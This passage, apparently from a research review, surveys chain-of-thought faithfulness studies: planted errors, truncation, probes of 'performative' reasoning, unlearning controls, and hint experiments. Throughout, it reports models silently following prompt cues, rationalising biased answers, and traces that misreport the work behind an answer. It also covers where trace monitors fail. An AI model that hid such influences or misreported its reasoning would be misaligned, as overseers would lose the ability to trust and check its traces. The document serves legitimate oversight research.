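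Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted a whole flawed argument instead. OpenAI's o3 wrote one for each of 7,186 items in seven tasks, each leading to a specific wrong answer. The researchers placed it at the start of the model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with an ordinary run. They tested twelve open models and scored only items on which the planted argument contradicted the model's own reasoning. A model passed an item if it met three conditions:

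- In the ordinary run, the reasoning and the answer took the same position, or the text explained the change.
- The same was true of the run with the planted argument, including the passage from the planted argument to the model's own reasoning.
- The planted argument changed the position of the reasoning or the answer.

The models failed on 49.7 percent of the scored items. Qwen3-32B passed most often (73.3 percent) and Magistral-Small least often (26.1 percent). Average pass rates were 24 percent for code, 28 percent for mathematics and 70 percent for legal decisions.

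The 49.7 percent is not a mismatch rate, because most failures involved the planted argument and unexplained changes of position were comparatively rare in ordinary runs. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often dropped that argument without giving a reason. The Qwen and R1 models more often changed position later, between their own reasoning and the explanation or answer, which is closer to the mismatches that Cao and colleagues counted. A model also fails the third condition if it points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, even though its text records exactly what happened. It fails because it has not changed position.

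Here too, adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on worked examples lowered the pass rate, from 60.1 to 46.3 percent for MiMo-7B and from 61.4 to 50.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards favour right answers without requiring coherent traces. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning may also make models better at resisting bad arguments, and such resistance can count as a failure in both studies. Another reason for caution is that Kang (2026) found cases in which changing a step also changed the causal relations the experiment was meant to test.

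### Recovering from a planted error

A smaller change makes it easier to see what a model does with a single step. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) took correct traces for school arithmetic problems, changed a number in each, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They checked by hand that carrying the changed number forward would lead to a wrong answer.

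In the egg problem, the altered trace might read "4 × 12 = 49". A model could write "that should be 48" and go on to 42. It could also continue with "48 − 6 = 42" without mentioning the error. Three annotators sorted the recoveries by whether the text contained a repair, which could be a comment on the error, a new calculation or the right value immediately after the wrong one. The table gives the results for GSM8K as shares of all responses.

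| Model | Error added | Right answer | With a repair in the text | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama-3 70B | 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

All three models recovered more often from the large error, which is easier to notice. GPT-4 usually corrected it in the text, while the other two mostly reached the right answer without a visible correction. These models are more than two years old, but Han and colleagues also found unstated corrections in much newer ones.

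Yee and colleagues call a recovery faithful if the trace visibly repairs the error, and unfaithful otherwise. This is narrower than faithfulness to the model's process, because a visible repair could itself be a rationalisation. The silent recoveries show that the model did not get its answer from the wrong number in the trace. It may still have used other parts of the trace, such as "4 × 12", which it could have multiplied again.

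GPT-4's results suggest that the written steps influenced its answers, but a single wrong step did not necessarily determine them. On GSM8K, it recovered from an altered number 95 percent of the time when the correct number had appeared earlier, 79 percent when the number was a new result, and only 26 percent when the same wrong result appeared twice.

### Other causes of a mismatch

If a trace ends in 48 and the model answers 42, the last written step almost certainly did not determine the answer. This inference holds only if the trace actually ended in 48 and the model wrote no more reasoning before answering.

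Extraction errors can violate the first condition. In RFEval, o3 and human annotators agreed about 95 percent of the time on which position a passage took. If a judge misreads 5 percent of conclusions and each misreading creates an apparent mismatch, a dataset with no real mismatches will show a mismatch rate of 5 percent. That is not far below the 8 percent that Cao and colleagues found on CVBench.

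Traces can also be missing or incomplete. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for inconsistencies in safety-test transcripts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. It flagged 0 to 26 percent of transcripts, depending on the model and test. Most of the flagged transcripts had reasoning that was absent or too thin to support the answer. Answers that outright reversed the reasoning were less common. One flagged DeepSeek transcript had no text in the reasoning field. Qwen3-8B left so many traces empty on one task that Han and colleagues excluded its score of 3 percent from their analysis.

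The highest rate, 26 percent, came from Gemini on questions about which stage of model development a text belonged to. In one case, its trace ended in favour of "evaluation", but it answered "pretraining". But Gemini supplies only a summary of its reasoning, so the full trace may have returned to "pretraining" after the last point in the summary. The judge also misses some real inconsistencies. It caught 71 percent of them on a test set of 60 transcripts.

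A late correction breaks the second condition. Some models write an explanation between the trace and the final answer, and the answer can change there. Xiong and colleagues found that, for most of the models they tested on GPQA-Diamond, the answer given after an explanation differed from the immediate answer about 30 percent of the time. Written reasoning may still have produced the changed answer, but in the explanation, which the comparison left out.

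In rare cases, the model seems unable to write the answer it has worked out. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a transcript in which the model kept writing "81.0 mW" although it had concluded that the answer was 405 or 810 mW. Such episodes occur in an estimated 0.01 percent or so of transcripts, far too few to explain the rates above.

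A builder can discard mismatched traces without knowing which of these causes applies. On PuzzleVQA, requiring a match would remove about 17 percent of the 7B model's correct responses, including any whose trace was sound but never named an option.

### Why agreement shows less

A model's answer often agrees with its trace even when the reasoning is wrong. Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Mitigating Misleading Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Selective Filtering*, built a system in which one small model writes a trace and a filter accepts or rejects it. A second model reads the answer from the trace if it is accepted, and answers from the question alone if it is rejected. The filter's training labels came from an answer check, which marked a trace valid whenever it led to the right answer.

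The system answered 87.2 percent of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 85.0 percent when it used every trace and 86.5 percent when a model answered without any. Wu and colleagues also checked samples of 50 traces by hand and found that 98 to 100 percent supported the extracted answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, only 2 percent of the traces were correct. A filter that required only that the trace agree with the answer would therefore have removed almost none of the bad traces.

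Checking for agreement also misses most silent recoveries, because the trace still ends in the answer the model gives. The trace and the text after it can also give different reasons for the same answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models acknowledged a hint in the trace but not in the text after it in 55.4 percent of cases, and did the reverse in 0.5 percent.

A matching conclusion also doesn't show that the steps before it decided the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared traces in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. These traces were 96 percent as similar to each other as traces that gave the same answer, and only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably when its answer did. Similarity is a limited measure, because adding one "not" can reverse an argument while leaving nearly all of its words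 unchanged. Still, nearly the same reasoning came before opposite answers, and the conclusion of each trace could match the answer that followed it.

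## Does the answer depend on the trace? Cutting and editing tests

A model can write a trace that ends in 42 whether it worked out the answer as it wrote or had settled on it beforehand. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by changing the trace, or the model's access to it, and checking whether the answer changes.

The stated conclusion makes these experiments harder to interpret. If a researcher alters the working but leaves "So 42" in place, the model can copy that line and give the same answer, even if it originally got 42 from the working. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps, so when they reworded traces, they changed only the beginning and had the model write the rest again.

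### Six tests

Lanham and colleagues proposed the first four tests in the table. The last two act on the model instead of the text.

| Test | What researchers change | What they measure | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | They cut the trace short and force an answer | How often the answer stays the same | If it stays the same, the model did not need the missing part |
| Mistake | They put an error in one step and let the model continue | How often the answer changes | If it changes, the model was using the text |
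| Paraphrase | They reword the steps | Accuracy | A drop suggests that the exact wording carried hidden information |
| Filler | They replace the trace with dots | Accuracy, compared with no trace | A gain suggests that extra computation helps, whatever the text says |
| Attention blocking | They stop the model from reading the trace while it answers | How far the answer probabilities shift | A large shift suggests that the answer draws on the trace |
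| Unlearning | They train the model to make one step's words unlikely, then ask the question without a trace | How often the answer changes | A change suggests that the model relied on what the step says |

When a test plants a mistake in the trace, a changed answer is easier to interpret than an unchanged one. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the sentence containing the mistake, or it may have corrected the error.

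### The results in 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks, with 100 traces per question. The traces were short, averaging about four sentences. In the truncation test, they cut each trace after every sentence, and also removed it entirely, asking for an answer each time. They then plotted the share of answers that matched the original against the share of the trace that remained, and used the area above the curve as the score. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed, and 0.44 means that it changed about 44 percent of the time, averaged over the cuts. They scored the mistake test the same way.

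| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
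| ARC-Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing a trace changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on the three science sets and more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA. The model relied on its traces most where it did badly without them, though they did not always help. On LogiQA, the traces changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag they lowered it by about five. Guessing may also account for some of the changed answers, since a model that is unsure with and without its trace may pick a different option each time.

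In one example of dependence, a planted mistake changed the model's final answer. In an AQuA question, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The original trace multiplied the two and got 7.2 percent, which is correct. After the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the trace, the model continued to 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

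Rewording the traces barely changed accuracy, so the model was probably not encoding useful information in its phrasing. Strings of dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, even when they were as long as the longest trace. So for this model, the content of the traces mattered, and the extra computation alone did not help.

Larger models depended on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Models smaller than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from traces, so they don't fit the trend. Lanham and colleagues found the same pattern in addition problems, where they could control the difficulty by using 2 to 16 numbers. The answer was more likely to be the same with and without a trace when the model was bigger or the sum was easier.

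They describe this as a loss of faithfulness, but the tests measure only whether the answer needed the trace. The paper warns that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning written before can be unfaithful. A model might compute 48 and then 42 internally before writing anything, then report exactly those steps. The only reason to be more suspicious of such a trace is that the answer would have been the same whatever the trace said.

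### Two traces that pass the same check

Suppose two models write the same trace for the egg problem: "Each box holds 12 eggs. 4 × 12 = 48. She breaks 6. 48 − 6 = 42, so 42." A researcher cuts the trace after each sentence and measures the probability that each model then assigns to 42.

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that settled at the start | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
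| Model that settled at the end | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Both traces pass the answer check. If the researcher joins the points with straight lines, the area above the curve is 0.02 for the first model and 0.71 for the second. Truncation therefore distinguishes two traces that no reader could tell apart. The last column doesn't distinguish them, because by then both models can copy the answer.

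A late rise does not guarantee good reasoning. If the question came with four options, a model that couldn't solve it might stay at 0.25 for three quarters of the trace, pick 42 at random in the last sentence and jump to 1.00. The area would be 0.66, almost as high as for the model that did the subtraction.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, found late jumps like this in real traces. They estimated the success rate at many points in a trace from continuations, as EntroCoT does, but typically used 128 at each point. They used AIME competition problems that a model solved only some of the time. The success rate stayed near zero until it jumped at the very end in 20 percent of the traces with the right answer from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14 percent from Qwen2.5-7B and none from Qwen3-32B. Most of the traces like this that the researchers read ended in a guess.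 In one, Qwen3-0.6B wrote that its earlier reasoning did not support its answer. These traces are flawed passes, but a truncation test would score their answers as highly dependent on the trace.

### Where in the trace the answer settles

Modern reasoning traces are far longer than those of 2023. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) analysed five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and found that 41 to 52 percent of the reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. The models often used these tokens to check or rephrase what they had already concluded.

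That share is easy to measure only after the trace is complete, because a model may keep the same answer for a while and then find an error. Min and colleagues tested a method that stops as soon as consecutive trial answers agree. It saved 82 percent of the tokens for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, but average accuracy over five test sets fell from 58.0 to 35.1 percent. Their own method, which waits until the steps become repetitive and the trial answer is both confident and stable, saved 36 percent of the tokens with an accuracy of 60.2 percent. Agreement between two trial answers is therefore poor evidence that the model has finished reasoning.

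Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the answer inside the model. They call a trace performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. To find such traces, they compared three ways to predict the model's final answer from an unfinished trace:

- An *attention probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations over the text so far. It learns to predict which option the model will eventually choose, whether or not that option is correct.
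- A *forced answer*, as in the truncation test.
- A *monitor*, a second language model that sees only the text and says which answer the trace has committed to, if any.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the text lags behind the model. The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the probe and the monitor became more accurate along the trace. A difference near 0 means they improved at about the same pace.

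| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (hard science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe was accurate almost from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, it gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 percent at the first step and every step after. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's probe and monitor improved together, as one would expect if the model was working out the answer in the trace. For GPT-OSS, the difference between probe and monitor on GPQA-Diamond was about half as large as on MMLU-Redux, so harder questions reduced performative reasoning in that model but did not eliminate it.

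Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show the contrast. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe was over 90 percent confident in the final answer throughout. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model considered the options. At step 38, the model turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

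Models backtracked or reconsidered in 2.0 percent of steps in the confident MMLU-Redux traces and 4.5 percent in the others. Boppana and colleagues take this difference as a sign that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty. They write in their abstract that these moments occur almost exclusively where the probe shows large shifts. That claim is too strong, because confident traces still had them at nearly half the rate of the others. The timing also varied by model and dataset. The written change tended to follow the internal one in some combinations, but in others it came first or showed no clear relation.

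A probe can show that information about the answer is present in the model without showing that the model uses it. Early stopping gives some further evidence. On MMLU-Redux, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95 percent confident and using the probe's answer kept 97 percent of the original accuracy with 68 percent fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 percent also kept 97 percent of the accuracy, with half the tokens. So even on hard questions, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote much more than it needed to.

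### Which steps matter, and whether a reader can tell

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, sampled 50 continuations from every step of traces from small Qwen3 models. They define the importance of a step as

importance = (chance of the original answer with the step) − (chance without it)

In one geometry trace, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, it proposed rechecking the setup of the problem, and the chance of reaching its eventual answer did not change. Later it wrote that the coordinates of one point might be wrong, found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent. The two sentences look similar, so a reader would have little reason to rate one far above the other.

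Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the important steps in a trace from its text. The more capable judges did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the sampling noise allowed. Training a judge for the task helped a lot on traces with wrong answers and much less on those with right ones. This makes filtered data harder to inspect, because important steps are hardest to recognise in the traces that pass an answer check.

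The study also found that more responses were likely to end correctly from the start in thinking mode, in which the model writes a long trace first. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses with a better than even chance of success at every step rose from 24 to 61 percent. Du and colleagues conclude that these problems were effectively solved before the response began. The experiment doesn't establish this, because each continuation could include hundreds of new steps. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication, which a model may do correctly every time but still has to do. Unlike a correct forced answer, a high chance of success at the start shows only that the model is reliable, not that it can manage without the rest of the trace.

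Other experiments by Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the content of traces helps models solve hard problems. They gave weaker models the opening of a stronger model's trace, and as little as the first 20 percent of the trace was enough for the weaker models to solve problems they had previously failed. The trace can't merely have described an answer the weaker model already had.

### Measuring influence inside the model

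Jia and colleagues turned necessity, their condition that the answer must depend causally on the trace, into two measurements. The first blocks attention, the mechanism by which a model reads earlier tokens. With prompt *P*, trace *C* and answer *A*, it compares the answer probabilities before and after the block:

necessity = *D*( *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*) )

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The second measurement leaves the model intact and uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each earlier token. It then computes the trace's share of the total sensitivity.

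To test the gradient and attention measures, the researchers compared two models on questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of its traces and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in 54.3 percent, so a good measure should give Qwen3-8B the higher faithfulness score. The gradient measure did, but the attention measure scored the DeepSeek model higher, even though blocking attention is the more direct test of what happens when the trace is missing. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence that gradients are reliable in general, but it is a good reason not to rely on blocking alone.

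Gradients can also help explain why a model gives a right answer after a wrong trace. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, checked 50 traces by hand on each of several tasks. A wrong trace preceded 7 of 21 right answers on one set of logic problems and 17 of 44 on another. The trace had less influence on these answers than usual. Li and colleagues found that the model had gone back to the question for facts missing from the trace.

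Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, extend the comparison to every step. They work out which earlier steps each new one logically needs, then score how much the model's prediction also depends on other parts of the trace. They consider a trace less faithful when this score is higher. On mathematics and multi-hop questions, the score was higher when the model was less certain of its answer, but it had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was correct. If that holds more widely, filtering for right answers will do little to select faithful traces.

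Unlearning tests a different kind of dependence. In a method that Martin Tutek and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers fine-tune the model to make the content words of one step unlikely, then ask the question again without a trace. If the answer changes, they infer that the model had been relying on the knowledge in that step. They count the test as successful on a question if unlearning any single step changes the answer at any of five stages of the fine-tuning.

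*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) added the missing controls. With Llama-3 8B, unlearning a real step changed the answer to 36.3 percent of questions, averaged over four datasets. Unlearning an unrelated sentence changed 22.1 percent, and unlearning the real step with its words shuffled changed 24.7 percent. In one case, the model changed its answer about which object refracts light after unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose. Well over half of the original effect may therefore come from disturbing the model. Longer traces also offer more chances for some step to change the answer, and the control rates rose with length too. For Llama-3 70B, the gap between the real test and the controls was much smaller, perhaps because a larger model has several routes to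 the same answer.

Because the model answers without a trace, even a clean unlearning result would show only whether the written steps match what the model has learned and uses when it answers directly. It would not show whether the model used the trace when it had one.

### Objections to the tests

A model doesn't need to reason about an easy question, such as the capital of France, and it would be odd to call its trace dishonest just because the answer was ready in advance. Boppana and colleagues' definition of performative reasoning partly avoids this problem because it concerns text that conceals the model's confidence. A trace that began "I know this one" and then gave reasons would not be performative, although a truncation test would score it the same as the "New World Order" trace.

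Conversely, a trace that the model needs can still leave out something important about its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested this by intervening on the traces of four Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models. The study distinguishes three levels of necessity and found cases at each level in which a monitor could not get the information it needed from the trace.

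Another objection is that edited traces are unlike anything the model normally sees. A model forced to answer in mid-sentence may fail because the request is strange, which would exaggerate its dependence on the missing text. Boppana and colleagues' results for smaller DeepSeek-R1 models provide some evidence of this. As those models reasoned, the probe became better at predicting their final answers, while the forced answers stayed about as inaccurate. Filler has the same weakness, which Lanham and colleagues suggest is why dots slightly lowered accuracy on two tasks. Resampling avoids the problem because the model continues its own unaltered text, but it measures something else and takes far more compute.

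Different tests also give different results, and later measures diverge more than early ones. Truncation and planted mistakes ranked Lanham and colleagues' eight tasks in nearly the same order, which is only partly reassuring because both tests edit the same text. In *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains models to write fewer performative steps, the rates of performative reasoning before that training were 0.6 percent on GSM8K, 1.6 percent on MMLU-Redux, 26.7 percent on programming problems and 52.7 percent on tool use. The MMLU-Redux rate was low although Boppana and colleagues found a lot of performative reasoning on that dataset, and the easy arithmetic problems in GSM8K had the lowest rate. The two studies count different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but a rate from one is little help in predicting what the other would find.

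Lanham and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that, without an independent record of the model's reasoning, there is no clear way to decide how much weight to give each test.

### Newer models need less written reasoning

The trend that Lanham and colleagues saw in model size has continued. The UK AI Security Institute tested unreleased models and concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the abstract of the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the tests, without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that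 would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) traced part of the change to the early stages of training. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they found that models solve more without a trace when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers more evidence for the link with text prediction. Developers want better prediction for its own sake, so they will probably keep producing models that can answer more and more questions without a trace.

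Wang and colleagues call the ability to solve a problem without writing out the reasoning an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. A model with this ability may still work through the problem in its trace when it has the chance, so researchers would have to run the tests again on its actual traces to find out whether it does.

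## Influences on the answer that the trace does not mention

Something in the prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in the trace. Tests that cut or edit the trace are poorly suited to finding such influences, so researchers change the prompt instead and, when the answer changes, check whether the trace mentions the change to the prompt.

### The hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the standard version of this experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. For each model and question, the steps were:

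1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed and the new answer is the cued option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the cue.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of cases in which the trace acknowledges the cue, among those in which the cue influenced the answer. Cases in which the model ignored the cue are excluded because there is no influence to report.

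The cue points to a wrong option because a switch to that option is easy to recognise. An answer check would reject every trace that makes this switch, but it would accept such traces if the cue pointed to the gold answer. Suppose the egg question has the options 36, 40, 42 and 48, and a model answers 48 because it leaves out the broken eggs. Given a note that a professor believes the answer is 42, the model writes "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 6 = 42. So 42." This trace passes the check whether the model got 42 from the subtraction or from the note.

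Models may leave a hint out of the trace more often when the hint is correct. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. This may be partly because a model that can solve a puzzle by itself has little need to mention a hint that agrees with its answer.

### How often traces acknowledge the cue

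Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They planted biases in prompts, for instance by arranging worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern, and found that models followed the biases without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. These rates are low, but Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models do.

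Young found higher rates, with the cue acknowledged in 7,161 of 10,276 cases (69.7 percent). Rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, nearly twice the earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since 2025, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

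Young scored the same traces in two ways, which makes the judge's effect easy to see. The first was to ask Claude Sonnet 4 whether the model's conclusion depended on the cue. The second was to search for telltale words and send only the traces without them to a panel of three model judges.

| What the cue tells the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
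| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor cue has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, probably because a trace can mention the professor and then argue for the option as if the professor's opinion had made no difference. A word search accepts that trace, while a judge checking whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion may reject it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) adds a third method, a word search alone, which gives an overall rate of 74.4 percent. The choice of method changed the rate for individual models by up to 30.6 points, so a difference of that size between two studies may come only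 from their methods.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* uses nearly the same data to compare the trace with the text after it. Its percentages are shares of the 10,506 responses, out of about 35,000, in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to.

| Where the hint's keywords appear | Responses | Share of 10,506 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the trace | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| In both | 3,402 | 32.4% |
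| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| Only in the text after the trace | 48 | 0.5% |

Many of the omissions occurred because the text after the trace was often just a letter, with no room to acknowledge anything. The keywords also include ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a trace of several thousand tokens can easily contain by chance. Some cases are harder to explain this way. On a question about diabetes, DeepSeek-R1's trace gave a reason for option B, but the model followed the hint and answered D. It then justified D with an argument about diluted urine that was not in the trace.

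### Cues that take work to follow

A model can copy a letter from a cue without writing anything down. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that a harder cue would leave evidence in the trace, because the model would have to write out the steps to decode it. They tested this only on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families, with questions that each model could answer correctly at least half the time.

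The simple cue gave the answer in a metadata tag. The complex cue gave a formula such as (X + D) mod 4, in which each letter stands for its place in the alphabet, starting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. For both cues, the researchers calculated

excess silent following = share choosing the cued option without acknowledging the cue − share choosing it when there is no cue

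The subtraction matters because a model will sometimes pick the cued option anyway. With the simple cue, the excess ranged from 3 points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With the complex cue, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex cues often, but its traces almost always showed the calculation.

Dhoot and colleagues caution that a model may ignore a complex cue because it can't decode the cue, or because it is less inclined to follow a cue once it has to reason explicitly. They also found that the need for a trace doesn't fully explain the results, since models usually wrote out the calculation even for cues they could decode without one. This habit helps anyone who reads traces, but training could remove it. Models also differ in how much they need a trace. Most of the eleven needed one to multiply large numbers, but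 Opus 4.8 barely did.

Cues can also reach a model through its tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The cue revealed the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It could be a plain summary or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. A mention of the cue was not enough to count as disclosure. The trace had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. The share of silent adoption is then

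silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60 percent of their traces state the decision to follow it, silent adoption is 20 percent. In all 15 models, silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models but widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption of cues in the user's message increased.

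Reading the trace also barely helped a monitor detect tailored answers. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and access to the trace raised its score by at most 0.02.

### Rationalisation without a planted cue

Planted cues are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden influences in plain factual questions. They asked each question in both directions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and removed pairs where both questions could have the same correct answer. If a model regularly answers no to both, each time with a plausible argument, at least one of the arguments probably did not determine the answer.

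One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" meant little for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. An answer check would keep the 198 correct responses, but none of them alone could reveal the model's tendency to answer no.

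To rule out ordinary mistakes, the researchers sampled ten responses to every question and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percent.
- The version it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

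| Model | Flagged pairs, out of 4,834 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of the questions remained ambiguous after filtering, so a rate this low is hard to distinguish from zero. These models are now old, but the higher rates show how often a biased answer can come with a plausible argument.

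The bias may instead arise because reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls. In about half of the flagged pairs, only the stated facts changed, such as a film's release date. But in some pairs (a median of 18 percent across models), the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, which a difference in recall cannot explain. The researchers could also partly detect the bias in a model's internal activations before the trace began.

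A different kind of misreporting occurs in competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, correctly concluded that an equation had solutions only for *n* = 1. It had tried a single unsuccessful example for *n* = 2 and then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" that appears nowhere in the trace. In a new conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. The trace reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning, and it also misreports the work behind that answer.

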